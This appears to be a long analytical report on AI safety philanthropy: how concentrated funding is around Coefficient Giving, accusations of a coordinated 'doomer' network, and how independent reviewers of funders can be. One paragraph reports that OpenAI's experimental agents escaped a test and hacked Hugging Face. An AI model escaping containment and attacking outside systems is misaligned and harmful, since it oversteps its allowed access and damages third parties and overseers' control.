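The most ambitious investigation is by Nirit Weiss-Blatt, a scholar of technology and culture who has spent years mapping the groups that warn about AI. Her *Nearly $3 Billion*, published in October 2026, puts funding for work on existential risk from AI (the risk that AI kills everyone or permanently ruins humanity's future) at $2.879 billion. Coefficient Giving accounts for about $2.034 billion of that, or 71%. Manifund, which supports AI safety, attributed almost the same share of the field's 2025 funding to Coefficient, so the two sides agree on how concentrated the money is.

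Weiss-Blatt could have published a larger total, $3.75 billion, but she left out $868.4 million.

Weiss-Blatt is not neutral about AI safety. In *The AI Doc's Falsehoods And False Balance* (2026), she criticised a documentary for giving people who fear AI the same standing as those who don't, when she thought the evidence overwhelmingly favoured the latter. That is a reason to check her figures, but they could be right even if she is wrong about the danger.

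Her totals have grown quickly. In an earlier X post, copied in the bookmark collection *Test Information Space*, she corrected two summaries of public data that had put the money at $500 million and $883 million. Both omitted $665 million belonging to the Future of Life Institute (FLI), a nonprofit that campaigns on AI risk. Adding it gives $1.17 billion and $1.55 billion, slightly more than the $1.1 billion and $1.5 billion she reported. But most of FLI's money came from a single cryptocurrency gift in 2021, so the $665 million is a measure of what FLI received, not what it had spent.

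The $2.034 billion figure for Coefficient Giving has the same problem, since it is hard to reach without counting money Coefficient had not yet given. The table is an attempt to rebuild the figure from other sources. The first row comes from Longterm Wiki, a reference site that takes it from an outsider's analysis, and the next two come from Coefficient itself.

| Coefficient's AI safety money | Amount | Status |
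|---|---|---|
| Grants from 2017 to 2024 | $336m | Mostly paid |
| Technical work, security and fieldbuilding, 2025 | $351m | Committed, some of it over several years |
| The same fields, 2026 | $1,000m | Forecast for the full year |
| Not explained by these figures | $347m | Unknown |
| Weiss-Blatt's figure | $2,034m | |

About half of the $2.034 billion therefore looks like what Coefficient expected to commit in 2026. The unexplained $347 million could be AI policy grants, which Coefficient's totals for those fields omit, and older grants missing from the first row. That row is probably too low, because Coefficient says it committed $168 million in 2024 alone, half of the row's eight-year total.

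Removing the entire 2026 forecast would cut Weiss-Blatt's total to about $1.9 billion. That would be too harsh, because Coefficient committed $352 million in August alone. The forecast is also plausible, since Semafor's *Coefficient Giving’s CEO on Silicon Valley $40 billion philanthropy boom* reports that Coefficient was on track to give away $2 billion across all causes in 2026.

Even firm commitments can take years to be spent. Coefficient's grant of more than $70 million to Redwood Research covers two years, and its $68 million for Epoch AI covers three. If it pays both in equal yearly instalments, it will spend about $58 million of the $138 million in the first year.

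Double counting is a smaller danger. Funders in this field often give to one another, as when the FTX Future Fund gave Longview $17.9 million. If Longview passed all of it on, adding up every funder's grants would give $35.8 million, although only $17.9 million reached the people doing the work. Counting each dollar only at its original donor, or only at its final recipient, avoids this. Even if all of the other funders' $845 million were Coefficient's money counted a second time, the total would still be $2.034 billion.

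### One donor network, many experts

The opponents' best argument would still work if the total were much smaller. They say that one network of donors pays the researchers who find dangers in AI, the journalists who report them, the campaigners who demand new laws and the evaluators who would help enforce those laws. In their view, the public thinks several independent experts agree, and the resulting alarm brings the network more money and power, which it uses to produce more alarm.

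*The Emerging AI Safety Blob* (2026), from the Foundation for Freedom Online, which campaigns against online censorship, calls this "a reinforcing system". In an X thread calling for a congressional investigation, Bass (2026) wrote of the same donors, "They are selling the problem, and then selling the solution to the problem". His examples were METR and the Tarbell Center, which supports journalists who cover AI. Crozier (2026) made a similar charge in the Washington Examiner article *Anthropic allies are behind 'independent' groups ringing AI alarm bells*. Bass went further, saying METR was "on Anthropic's payroll", but the link he describes is that METR's funders depend on a foundation that holds Anthropic shares.

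The events of July 2026 illustrate the argument. OpenAI and Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, disclosed that OpenAI's experimental agents had escaped from a test and hacked Hugging Face. Redwood's chief scientist helped investigate. Coefficient Giving calls the investigation "independent", but Stan points out that Redwood was operating on a $36 million grant from Coefficient. A week after the disclosure, about 1,300 employees of AI companies signed *Pacing the Frontier*, an open letter asking the government to slow the automation of AI development. Encode AI, which the Survival and Flourishing Fund supports, helped organise the letter. Transformer, whose main funder is Coefficient, covers AI policy for readers in Washington.

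Agreement is weaker evidence when the sources are not independent, as with the eight rejections of CAIP. A legislator could easily overlook this and count Redwood, Encode and Transformer as three separate reasons to worry. If one alarmed expert doubles the odds that a danger is real, three independent ones multiply the odds by eight, but the multiplier should be much closer to two if the same donors picked all three experts because they were already worried.

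This would be true even if the donors never told anyone what to say, because they can get the same effect by choosing whom to fund. Redwood's investigation was independent of OpenAI, which matters most for finding out what OpenAI's agents did, but not of the largest funder of people who worry about such agents.

The argument is weaker against facts that come from outside the network. OpenAI and Hugging Face disclosed the hack themselves, and it embarrassed OpenAI. The letter's signatories worked for AI companies, not for Coefficient's grantees. Shared funding is a good reason to look for confirmation elsewhere, and the disclosures and the letter provide some.

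Some of the campaigning is openly organised. TWiST Ticker's *Inside the Doomer Industrial Complex* summarises a Washington Post investigation that found ControlAI, FLI and the Seismic Foundation working with influencers to spread warnings about superintelligent AI. The paid campaign is therefore well documented, but people dispute whether it explains the wider alarm and whether its backers planned the events that caused that alarm.

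### From shared ties to a plot

*How Effective Altruists Coordinated the AI Slowdown Narrative* (Wang, 2026), an article in the conservative student newspaper the Stanford Review, argues that effective altruists made a "premeditated effort" to win public support for a government-imposed slowdown. Wang says they used the Hugging Face hack, the employees' letter and Coxon's resignation to gain influence.

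Most of Wang's individual facts come from public records. Page Hedley, who leads Guidelight AI Standards, the other group behind the letter, has had an account on the EA Forum since 2015 and was a director at Longview from 2024 to 2025. He also advises the Forecasting Research Institute, which gets most of its money from Coefficient. Steven Adler, who founded Guidelight, donated to the Jobs and Democracy PAC in April. Most of the PAC's money comes from Public First, whose primary funder is Anthropic.

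These facts show that the letter's organisers knew the AI safety world well and had ties to its donors. Wang infers premeditation mainly from those ties and the order of events. Two days after OpenAI disclosed the hack, Representative Ted Lieu introduced a bill requiring an off switch for AI systems, citing the hack as the reason. A prepared campaign could have moved that fast, but so could a politician who had already drafted a bill. Evidence of planning would have to date from before the disclosure, such as messages about how to exploit the next incident or a grant made for that purpose.

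Some of Wang's links are also weak. The FTX money reached Longview in 2022, about two years before Hedley worked there. Wang ties Adler to effective altruism partly through a job at the Roots of Progress Institute, which exists to promote technological progress. Wang also notes that Anthropic ranks second among Lieu's contributors and first among those of Jay Obernolte, a Republican who introduced an amended AI bill on the same day. The rankings come from OpenSecrets, which combines donations from a company's employees and its political committee, so they do not show that Anthropic's management paid for either bill.

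The Foundation for Freedom Online relies even more on resemblance, arguing that AI safety is starting to look like the network of experts who pressed social media companies to remove posts. Its most detailed example is Aviv Ovadya, who in 2021 suggested ways for Facebook to restrict Donald Trump's account without banning it, including a seven-day delay before posts appeared. Two years later, OpenAI named him to a committee advising on ten $100,000 grants for experiments in involving the public in setting rules for AI.

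Both facts are documented, and they show that one person moved from debates about social media to debates about AI. But the $1 million came from OpenAI, not from the philanthropic funders. The foundation also objects that METR works with RAND, a research organisation that gets more than half its money from the federal government. The Trump administration ran that government in September 2026, so RAND's funding is hard to reconcile with a plot by AI safety donors against the administration's policy.

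### The White House and the "doomers"

The Trump administration made the broadest accusations. David Sacks, a Trump adviser, said organisations linked to effective altruism belonged to a "Doomer Industrial Complex" pushing for tougher regulation (Scribner, 2026, *This obscure philosophy has become Trump's new AI bogeyman*). Trump said the fear that AI would take over the world was a hoax. The Defense Department posted the slogan "Americanism, not effective altruism", and its under secretary Emil Michael called the movement's ideology "pretty dystopian".

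Sacks had been using Weiss-Blatt's work for almost a year. In November 2025, when he was the White House's AI czar, he cited her research to argue that public distrust of AI was manufactured (Fortune, 2025). Her total at the time was just over $1 billion.

The connections behind these charges are real. Effective altruists fund much of AI safety, and journalists have found many ties between the movement and Anthropic's early staff and funders. But Scribner also mentions a reported $30 million donation from Open Philanthropy to OpenAI in 2017, which fits poorly with the claim of a campaign against AI. Officials also treat the funding as proof that the fear of AI is false, which it does not show. According to *David Sacks paints AI panic as political ploy for major players* (Hallas, 2026), Sacks also suggested that someone had "orchestrated" Coxon's resignation, but a list of donors cannot establish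 that anyone planned it.

Gold (2026), in *Behind the Trump administration’s pro-AI meme campaign*, described the administration's own campaign to cast effective altruists as the enemy. Curi and Caputo (2026), in *Trump allies open new front on Anthropic CEO*, reported a parallel effort to make Dario Amodei the face of AI "doomerism".

*How 'Effective Altruism' went from fringe philosophy to Trump's AI villain* (Forlini, 2026) presents the attacks as a way to discredit a much wider worry about AI before it leads to laws. It cites a Politico poll in which 63% of Americans saw at least a moderate risk of AI destroying humanity. Donors can be paying very few of these people, though a campaign might have influenced them. By mid-October the administration was itself acting on part of this worry. *Leading the Future stumbles as pro-safety PACs gain ground* (Hashim and Irwin, 2026) reports that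 the administration's new AI task force commissioned a report on the risks and asked Michael to set up a system for reporting AI incidents.

### Who pays for the backlash?

Johnston, writing for the newsletter Model Republic, used the opponents' own method to investigate them. He used keyword searches and AI tools to collect more than 10,000 posts from X and identify dozens of accounts that were attacking AI safety. He then sorted the posts into nine lines of attack, such as calling effective altruism a "doomer cult" or criticising METR. All nine had been in use for some time, and all rose sharply immediately after Coxon resigned.

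Many of the busiest accounts had ties to the AI industry or the White House. They included the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz and Leading the Future, a political committee the firm helps fund. Johnston concluded that industry insiders and political groups were responsible for much of the backlash. He conceded that AI safety groups were well funded too, and that any powerful interest group deserves scepticism.

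Johnston's evidence has much the same weakness as Wang's. A burst of criticism after a thread with 173 million views could come from a coordinated campaign, or from many people reading the same thread and disliking it. He also started by searching for accounts promoting the attacks, so his sample cannot show how much of the criticism came from people with no stake in the industry.

Johnston names Brian Roemmele and Mike Adams as frequent critics with no known industry ties, along with Jim Stewartson, a left-wing commentator who dismisses fears about AI as industry hype. The independent journalist Kat Tenbarge is another critic from outside Trump's camp. In *I don’t believe AI will kill us all*, Tenbarge (2026) described a "billionaire campaign to profit from your panic" and noted that Coxon had reportedly worked at Anthropic for only about six weeks, or a few months at most. Industry money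 cannot explain why these people object, and even if the industry had paid for every account in Johnston's sample, that would not make Weiss-Blatt's arithmetic wrong.

The industry's money also did not overwhelm the other side in that autumn's midterms, although Leading the Future had started with more than $100 million. *The AI Factions* (Gage, 2026) counts $27.9 million spent by political committees that oppose strict AI rules, against $44.4 million by those that favour AI safety or a more populist hostility to AI. *AI safety money floods into political races* (Curi, 2026) had reported the surge in safety money three weeks before the vote. Gage's figures come from a tracker run by Transformer, which Coefficient funds, so the outlet supplied evidence that its own side had spent more. The underlying filings are public.

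### Influence without results

Friendly reviewers mostly looked at one fund or one grant at a time. GWWC could have read every file at the LTFF without learning how many experts at a congressional hearing depended on the same few donors. Opponents found these connections by looking across the whole network and searching campaign-finance records, work histories and lists of supporters that friendly reviewers had largely ignored. A funder's allies could use the same records to look for grantees that the public wrongly assumes are independent of one another.

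But the opponents never assess whether the grants worked or estimate what would have happened without them. The $100,000 that the LTFF gave Lone Pine Games for a video game that was never released would count the same in a funding map as $100,000 that made AI systems safer. Opponents treat the size and reach of the network as the harm, so a grant that achieved its purpose would look worse to them than one that failed.

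The opponents directly disagree with Green-Lowe, who looked at the same field and saw too little advocacy. Applying his former colleague's range for the share spent on direct lobbying to Weiss-Blatt's total of $2.879 billion gives between $29 million and $432 million. The opponents would reply that direct lobbying is too narrow a measure, because a journalism fellowship or an alarming test result can also influence legislators. Sorting the total by what grantees did with the money would show how much of the disagreement is about the amount spent and how much is about what counts as advocacy.

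## How independent can a reviewer be who depends on the funder?

Political opponents owe the funders nothing, but they lack the files and often the expertise needed to judge individual grants. Reviewers who have both usually depend on the funders in some way. They may take a funder's money, hope for a grant or a job later, need permission to see files, have friends on the staff, or share the funder's beliefs. Any one of these can soften criticism on its own, so a remedy for one may not fix the others. For example, a reviewer with a secure university salary can still be reluctant to embarrass a friend.

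Most of the evidence that AI safety funders have escaped criticism in these ways is testimony, and much of it is second-hand.

### Current grantees

The simplest worry is that a funder will cut off a grantee who criticises it. Habryka made a subtler accusation on LessWrong, writing that Open Philanthropy wanted grantees who would not say anything strange or controversial. He said it never told them so, but people who failed to infer this got less and less money. He labelled the details as speculation but was confident of the broad pattern. His claim is hard to disprove because an unstated rule leaves no record and almost any rejection would seem to fit it.

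He also had the impression that FAR.AI had been unhappy with pressure from Open Philanthropy to train more newcomers and do less of the research FAR.AI thought important, though his account is secondhand. If he is right, the money affected what FAR.AI worked on, which anyone looking only for silenced critics would miss.

Another commenter said they had seen Open Philanthropy try to block or restrain several efforts to explain AI risk to policymakers, but did not name the efforts. The commenter said the funder might have thought the people involved were too inexperienced, and added that the funder's attempts to restrain such work had become less severe.

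There is better, published evidence that payment does not always silence a grantee. In one article, Transformer disclosed that Coefficient was its primary funder and published Elmore's accusation that Coefficient serves Anthropic's interests. The article also warned that Anthropic's employees would not correct Coefficient's blind spots if they let Coefficient decide where their money went. Muehlhauser has said that Open Philanthropy funded hundreds of people who disagreed with it on fundamental points, including whether AI poses a catastrophic risk. His statement is reassuring about disagreements over AI, but saying that a funder is wrong about AI is less personal than saying that its staff choose bad grants.

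### What Cremer and Kemp reported

People who have never had a grant can still hope for one. In December 2021 Carla Zoe Cremer and Luke Kemp released *Democratising Risk*, a paper arguing that research on existential risk lacked a rigorous method and relied too heavily on one utopian school of thought. At the same time, they published an account of how the paper had been received.

The paper went through 28 versions and more than 20 reviewers. Cremer and Kemp said they lost friends, collaborators and mentors in arguments over whether to publish it, whether it would upset the scholars it criticised, and whether EA funders would turn against them and their institutions. They said some people tried to prevent publication, largely for fear of offending funders. Senior scholars told them privately that criticising the movement's central figures could make it impossible to get money from sources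 such as Open Philanthropy. Others thanked them for writing what they would not have dared to write themselves.

The only evidence for this is Cremer and Kemp's own testimony. They named none of the people who had pressed them, published no messages and described no threat from a funder. They wrote that they did not know whether the fears were justified. They had also picked about half of the reviewers for their expected scepticism, so some resistance was bound to follow. One reader thought most of the hostility arose because the paper often made claims without arguing for them.

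Aaron Gertler thought the fears were unwarranted. He had worked at CEA for three years and heard many private conversations among the movement's leaders and large funders. He pointed out that Open Philanthropy could not cut funding it did not provide, apparently referring to the Cambridge research centre where Kemp worked. This addresses the fear of losing a grant, but the senior scholars had described the fear of never getting one. Gertler's reply is also testimony, though he said he did not rely on the movement for money.

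Fear of how a funder might react can suppress criticism even when the fear is mistaken. A senior scholar might talk a junior one out of publishing a critical paper, for example, without the funder ever hearing of it.

William MacAskill, one of effective altruism's founders, replied that he was pained by the account and would be glad to fund in-depth criticism of the movement's ideas, and he asked anyone interested to write to him. The offer suggests that not everyone with money wanted critics to stay silent, but a critic who accepted it would have had to apply to one of the most prominent defenders of those ideas.

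A year later, after FTX collapsed, a group of the movement's members published a long critique anonymously. They said that signing it could threaten their careers, their access to the movement's spaces and their chances of ever being funded again. When a reader asked for examples of criticism that fear had suppressed, they replied that there would be few, since such criticism goes unpublished. They pointed to Cremer and Kemp, to their own anonymity and to several commenters who said they had kept quiet out of fear. The pseudonymous entrants in the 2022 contest fit the same pattern, since they mostly criticised the movement's employers.

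The lack of published criticism does not settle the question. *Criticism thread*, an EA Forum post inviting complaints about Open Philanthropy, noted that Moskovitz had described the forum as a kind of appeals board for the funder's conflicts of interest. But the post also reported finding few specific criticisms of Open Philanthropy there. People may have been afraid, satisfied, or too poorly informed to complain about particular grants. These explanations can't be told apart on a forum that depends on volunteers signing their names to criticism.

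Jobs create a similar problem, because the field is small and people move around within it. In *Leaving Open Philanthropy, going to Anthropic*, Carlsmith (2025) described leaving the funder after almost seven years to help design the character of Anthropic's AI, Claude. He had led the team that investigated the beliefs behind Open Philanthropy's AI grants. He showed the post to both organisations' communications staff before publishing it, and stressed that he spoke only for himself. Sharing a post in advance like this is an ordinary courtesy in many professions, but if people routinely do it when leaving on good terms, readers should expect farewell posts to omit some criticism their writers would make in private.

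### Files, friends and shared beliefs

A funder can punish a harsh reviewer by withholding its files, but this did not happen in the best-documented case. GWWC criticised the LTFF in 2023, and EA Funds has since agreed to let GWWC evaluate the fund's successor. GWWC had more trouble getting access in the first place, since most of the funders it approached in 2026 were not ready to be evaluated. A funder that expects a bad result can avoid evaluation by staying unready, and outsiders will not know the reason.

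Friendship has had a measurable effect on Sempere's LTFF audit, which left out 18% of the grants, and about a fifth of the money, because of possible conflicts of interest. He handled the conflict honestly, but readers still didn't get his verdicts on those grants, just as they didn't get the votes of contest judges who stepped aside. Cremer and Kemp's loss of friends and mentors is more worrying evidence, but again we have only their word for it.

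Shared beliefs are harder to notice because the reviewer feels no pressure. Cremer and Kemp reported that how strongly reviewers identified with effective altruism best predicted how badly they reacted to the paper. They published no measurements, and they could easily have been misled because the sample was only about 20 people and they were judging the attitudes of their own critics. The long-overlooked flaw in Cotra's comparisons between brains and machines is a more concrete example of a blind spot, although critics who disagreed with her missed it too.

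Funders can also produce agreement by choosing whom to support. *EA as a Moloch nobody chose*, an EA Forum post, argues that donations from Anthropic's employees could shape the field this way without anyone giving instructions. Groups whose views the donors like would grow, and the others would shrink. The post concedes that the company employs thousands of people with varied opinions, some of whom may fund work critical of it. But the argument still holds if most of the money goes to groups with similar views. A reviewer hired from the groups that grew could be sincere and still be very unlikely to question the donors' assumptions.

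In *Manufacturing Independence in AI Evaluation*, Bak-Coleman (2026) found signs of a closed circle among organisations that evaluate AI companies. Twelve of them belong to the AI Evaluator Forum, which published an open letter calling for "meaningfully independent" evaluators. Bak-Coleman traced recurring names across their boards and staffs. One METR board member, for example, had previously been a founding adviser to Transluce, another evaluator. Bak-Coleman also pointed out that many of the groups had grown with effective altruists' money. He regards predictions that AI will destroy humanity as crank claims, so he started out unsympathetic. The overlaps are real, but he did not identify an evaluation that they had distorted.

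### Do grantees go easy on Anthropic?

Habryka thought that Open Philanthropy's grantees could criticise OpenAI freely after the funder's relationship with that company broke down, but that criticising Anthropic was "slightly risky". He thought grantees would be fine if they mixed criticism with praise, but not if they said that the company should stop. He added that the funder's concern for its reputation did more damage elsewhere. Another person on LessWrong had heard a few people complain that Open Philanthropy made it harder to campaign for AI safety laws because it worried about the effect on Anthropic. This is hearsay, and someone in the discussion asked for specific examples.

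Muehlhauser denied protecting any AI company, and his colleague collected examples of criticism, including a review of Anthropic's research by an outside scientist. But Muehlhauser called the list a convenience sample, so it cannot show how many other grantees hold back. Habryka also questioned whether one of the people on the list was a grantee at all.

By late 2026, Anthropic and much of the AI safety field were openly split, according to *Inside Anthropic's culture clash* (Nolan, 2026). Adler, the co-founder of Guidelight, told Nolan that many researchers he knew considered Anthropic the company most likely to "get everyone killed". More than 100 people protested outside its headquarters on the day it listed on the stock market. This is strong evidence against a field-wide taboo on criticising Anthropic, but weaker evidence about Coefficient's grantees, because Nolan did not sort the critics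 by who paid them, and criticising Anthropic is still easier than criticising the people who approve one's budget.

### The funders' own conflicts

A reviewer who depends on a funder also takes on some of the funder's interests. Moskovitz was an early investor in Anthropic. According to Pollard, a spokesperson said that he and Tuna moved their stake into a nonprofit in 2025 so that they would not personally profit from it. They have not named the nonprofit. The transfer removes the most obvious conflict of interest, but a nonprofit that holds Anthropic shares can still give away more if the company prospers. Donors who care about what it supports would then have a reason to want Anthropic to do well, even without profiting personally.

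Coefficient also has personal ties to Anthropic. Karnofsky, who co-founded it as Open Philanthropy and used to oversee its AI grants, now works at Anthropic and is married to the company's president, Daniela Amodei. Transformer reports that he led work on the 2026 version of Anthropic's policy for managing dangerous AI. Berger, who now runs Coefficient, denied that it had taken Anthropic's side. "We're definitely not the Anthropic Foundation," he told Semafor, adding that Coefficient had no comparable personal stake in the rivalry between Anthropic and OpenAI. He mentioned that the OpenAI Foundation had hired away one of his colleagues. Ties to both companies may partly offset each other when a funder has to choose between them, but not when it considers whether both should slow down.

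The share of the field's money that comes from AI companies' employees is likely to grow quickly. Anthropic's 2026 policy recommends that bodies with no financial interest in the company review its safety claims, but Karnofsky pointed out that Anthropic's employees could become a major source of donations to the kinds of nonprofit that might do those reviews. Anthropic also plans to put 5% of its shares into a public benefit fund. Those shares would be worth $75 billion at the $1.5 trillion valuation that Pollard cites. If 1% of that went to AI safety, it would exceed everything the main funders gave the field in 2025.

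Groups that might receive this money have very different rules. METR told Transformer that it refuses donations from AI companies, their executives and people it works with directly on major risk decisions, and that in practice it had been even stricter. The Tarbell Center, Transformer's publisher, turns down gifts from employees of the leading AI developers. Epoch AI accepts money from AI companies, while FAR.AI and the Center for AI Safety had published no policy on gifts from AI company employees.

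Even a strict rule of this kind leaves two gaps. An organisation can refuse all of Anthropic's money and still depend on Coefficient. A reviewer who refuses direct gifts from Anthropic employees might still receive their money through a pooled fund. Pooling reduces the donor's influence over the reviewer but makes the connection harder for readers to see.

A commenter on the EA Forum worried that hopes of Anthropic money could distort the movement's judgement, leading people to criticise Anthropic too gently, criticise OpenAI too harshly, or slant their policy proposals in Anthropic's favour. Stan adds that scrutiny of AI companies increasingly depends on those companies' share prices. If a review led to rules that cut the companies' value, it could also shrink the donations that pay for the next review. As Chen suspected, this may be just as true of Tallinn's and Moskovitz's money as of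 the employees'.

### The pollution auditors of Gujarat

Economists have tested what happens when auditors stop depending on the organisations they audit. In the Indian state of Gujarat, the law required highly polluting factories to hire private auditors, who visited three times a year and reported to the state's pollution regulator. *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues, 2013) describes a two-year experiment, run with the regulator, that changed this system for about half of 473 factories, chosen at random.

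| | Usual system | New arrangement |
|---|---|---|
| Who chose the auditor | The factory | The researchers, at random |
| Who paid | The factory, about 24,000 rupees on average | A central pool, 45,000 rupees |
| Who checked the readings | Hardly anyone | Engineering colleges, which measured a random 20% again |
| Reward for accuracy | None | Higher pay for the more accurate half of auditors, in the second year |

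Under the usual system, 29% of audit readings falsely showed a factory meeting the pollution limit. Many of these readings were just below the limit, where they looked plausible. The new arrangement cut such false readings by 23 percentage points, or 80%, to about 6%. The factories also polluted less, presumably because they expected the regulator to get honest reports.

During the same period, some auditing firms inspected both factories that had hired them and factories that had not. The same firm reported more truthfully when the factory had not hired it, so the dishonesty came largely from the hiring arrangement rather than the character of particular auditors. For AI safety, this suggests that choosing reviewers with good reputations is not enough to ensure honest reviews.

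Gujarat already had rules meant to keep auditors honest. Auditors had to renew their certification every two years, could not audit the same factory for more than three years in a row, and could lose their licence for false reports. These rules achieved little while factories still chose and paid their auditors and almost nobody checked the readings.

The trial cannot show which change mattered most, because every factory in the new arrangement got all the changes together. Duflo and colleagues have some evidence from outside the randomised comparison that paying for accuracy helped in the second year. They also argue that the changes depend on one another. If factories still chose their auditors, for instance, auditors would benefit from a reputation for leniency even with occasional checks.

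An AI safety funder could copy the random assignment and the central pool without much difficulty, but not the colleges' check. The colleges usually returned within a couple of weeks and measured the same chemicals at the same outlet, whereas no instrument can measure how much a grant reduced the risk from AI.

A second reviewer could still check simpler facts, such as whether a grantee produced the promised paper, how many people finished a training programme, or whether the first reviewer described the funder's files accurately. Repeating a random fifth of these checks would catch careless or invented claims. The same method would fail for judgements of a grant's value. Suppose two reviewers share the funder's optimism and both rate a worthless grant eight out of ten. A bonus for accuracy, measured by agreement, would reward them both and penalise a third reviewer who correctly gave the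 grant a two.

Gujarat's regulator could also close factories or cut off their electricity. Nobody has comparable power over a private foundation, which can withdraw from a scheme when it dislikes the results.

### What sponsorship does to medical research

Cochrane's *Industry sponsorship and research outcome* combines 75 papers that compared drug and medical device studies by who funded them. Studies sponsored by the manufacturer were 1.27 times as likely as independently funded ones to find that the product worked, and 1.34 times as likely to reach a favourable overall conclusion.

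Standard quality checks did not explain the gap. On most measures, the sponsored studies looked as sound as the others, and they did slightly better at keeping patients and doctors from knowing who had received which treatment. The sponsored studies' conclusions agreed with their results about a sixth less often. The evidence was of moderate quality for results and weaker for conclusions.

A later analysis, *Commercial funding and estimated intervention effects*, found that trials in which a company was likely to have influenced the work exaggerated a treatment's benefits by an average of 12%, with a plausible range of 3% to 21%. These results differ from earlier work and, according to the paper, need confirmation, but they support distinguishing between paying for a study and having a say in its design, analysis or reporting.

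These numbers do not transfer to AI safety. A drug company can earn billions from a favourable trial, while a foundation gains reputation and perhaps some new donors from a favourable review, so its incentive should be weaker. But sponsorship made a difference even in medicine, where researchers have to count how many patients recovered. A reviewer of AI safety grants has far more freedom to choose what counts as success and how to describe it. The finding about quality checks is the most relevant to donors, because it means that a competent-looking method does not prove that the funder had no influence.

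### What independence costs

Fully independent reviewers lack inside information, and this repeatedly hurt the earlier outside reviews. An insider could have taken a few minutes to warn the auditor of Open Philanthropy's technical grants that the list was incomplete, tell Weiss-Blatt how much of Coefficient's money was only a forecast, and explain to Plant what the funder meant by a worldview.

Few people can judge a proposal in alignment theory, and those who can have usually studied or worked with the people who write them, and probably with the funder's advisers too. A panel that excluded everyone with such a connection would have few members who could tell a promising idea from a confused one. GWWC's reviewers, who lacked this expertise, had to take much of one technical grant on trust.

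Access also depends on trust. Funders' files contain frank remarks about named people, many of them private individuals early in their careers. A funder would be careless to show these remarks to anyone who promised to be independent. Grantees might also stop admitting failures if they expected a hostile reader.

One organisation's independence can make others more dependent. According to Habryka, METR and another research group tried to avoid Open Philanthropy's money because of possible conflicts, and so took up a very large share of what the other funders could give. Organisations with a weaker claim on those funders then had little choice but to apply to Open Philanthropy. This problem should ease as new donors arrive, but many of them will work for the companies that METR evaluates.

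These are good reasons for allowing a reviewer who knows the field to talk to the funder, but they do not justify letting the funder pick the reviewer, set the fee after seeing a draft, or decide whether to publish the review.

### Which remedies would help?

Several funders could pay for reviews through a common pool and have somebody else hire the reviewers. This would loosen the link between a reviewer's verdict and their next payment. But Coefficient would probably supply most of the money, and reviewers might hesitate to criticize it if they knew it could leave after a bad review. The contributions would have to be binding for several years, and the fee would have to cover the cost of the work. Gujarat's pool paid auditors nearly twice what factories had been paying, because the old price often did not cover the cost of taking the readings.

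Random assignment would stop a funder from choosing a friendly reviewer, but it needs a long enough list of reviewers. Suppose 60 people are competent to review AI safety grants, 70% of them depend on Coefficient, and a third of the rest know the relevant specialism. That leaves six people to draw from, who probably all know one another. Reviewers from neighbouring fields, such as computer security or science policy, could lengthen the list if they had an expert to consult. The pool's managers could more easily randomise the choice of grants, reviewing every very large grant and a random sample of the small ones so the funder could not submit only its successes.

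Agreeing on publication in advance takes little effort and would help with several kinds of dependence. The contract could let the funder correct facts, remove private details and attach a reply, but set a date when the report will be published regardless. Sempere's private contest entry had no such date. Small grants to individuals need more care, and for these the reviewer could publish totals and patterns without names. Some funders would refuse to open their files on these terms. Donors could learn from those refusals if the pool published a list of who had declined, though they should make allowances for funds that are too new to review.

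Anonymity protects critics who fear for their careers, but it also hides their motives. A trusted intermediary could check a critic's experience and publish a short statement of any conflicts without naming the critic. SFF already relies on a few anonymous evaluators. But detailed criticism is hard to keep anonymous in such a small field, because only a handful of people may know the facts. Cremer and Kemp considered publishing anonymously and decided against it, partly because they wanted a community in which nobody would need to.

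Of these remedies, only a hostile panel directly addresses shared beliefs. Nielsen proposed one for judging essays. A funder could adapt the idea by giving the same files to one sympathetic reviewer and one opponent. They would have to publish a joint list of facts, such as what the grantee promised and delivered, before writing separate verdicts. Readers could then see which disagreements were about the grant and which were about whether AI is dangerous. The opponent would have to sign a confidentiality agreement, and a funder under political attack might reasonably fear a leak.

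The commenter on Nicolae's post wanted funders to spend 2% of their grant money on outside review, and used the LTFF as an example. For a fund that gives away $1 million a year, that is $20,000 a year, or $60,000 for a review covering three years. The commenter thought a very competent person could do a pretty good job in four to six months.

At an average of about $40,000 each, the LTFF would make about 75 grants in three years. A five-month review would allow about 105 working days, or 1.4 days per grant, whereas GWWC spent ten days on the whole fund. The review's $60,000 cost would otherwise pay for one and a half more grants, so the review would be worth the money if it made the fund's later grants just over 2% more valuable.

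The same percentage makes no sense for the largest funder. Coefficient's staff expected to direct about $1 billion from Good Ventures to AI in 2026, according to *AI safety is extremely bottlenecked on grantmakers*.

| | Small fund | Coefficient's AI grants |
|---|---|---|
| Grants per year | $1m | $1bn |
| 2% over three years | $60,000 | $60m |
| Reviewer time at $12,000 a month | 5 months | 5,000 months |
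| Full-time reviewers for three years | fewer than one | 139 |

That is at least twice as many people as Hazell thought worked in AI safety grantmaking worldwide. Coefficient has already had to close one open call for proposals because it lacked staff, so a large review would compete with grantmaking for the same people. A tenth of a percent, or $1 million a year, would be more realistic and would pay for about seven full-time reviewers.

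Another commenter on Nicolae's post suggested a cheaper approach, in which the fund would automatically send every grantee a form showing what they had promised in their application and asking what they had achieved. Somebody would check a random selection of the answers. This is close to Gujarat's repeat measurements, and for a grant like the video game it would have been enough to establish that no game had come out.

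Neither the form nor the $60,000 review could provide much evidence of whether a small hits-based fund was good at finding hits. If one grant in a hundred is a great success, a fund that makes 75 grants has a 47% chance of having no great successes, regardless of how independent its reviewer is.

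## What did funders change after being criticised?

An outside review is worth paying for only if the funder might act on it. AI safety funders have changed a great deal since their critics began writing, but it is hard to tell which changes the criticism caused, because funders have also hired staff, gained and lost donors, and watched AI improve faster than most of them expected. For example, Open Philanthropy more than tripled its giving to technical research in 2025, but any complaints in 2024 that it gave too little may have had nothing to do with the increase.

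A critic deserves credit for a change if the criticism came first, the funder either named it as a reason or made a change that closely matches it, and no other cause explains the change as well. The last condition concerns the critic's counterfactual impact, which depends on whether the funder would have made the change anyway. The link between criticism and change is strong if all three conditions hold, possible if another cause explains the change about equally well, and weak if another cause explains it better or the change was under way before the criticism.

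### A corrected deworming estimate

The clearest case comes from global health. *Deworming and decay* (July 2022), by McGuire, Dupret and Plant of the Happier Lives Institute, challenged GiveWell's estimate of the benefit of treating children for parasitic worms. The pills are cheap, and GiveWell thought their main benefit was that treated children earned more as adults. Its evidence came mostly from one experiment in Kenya, with surveys about 10, 15 and 20 years after treatment. GiveWell averaged the results and assumed that the gain in income would stay constant for 40 years.

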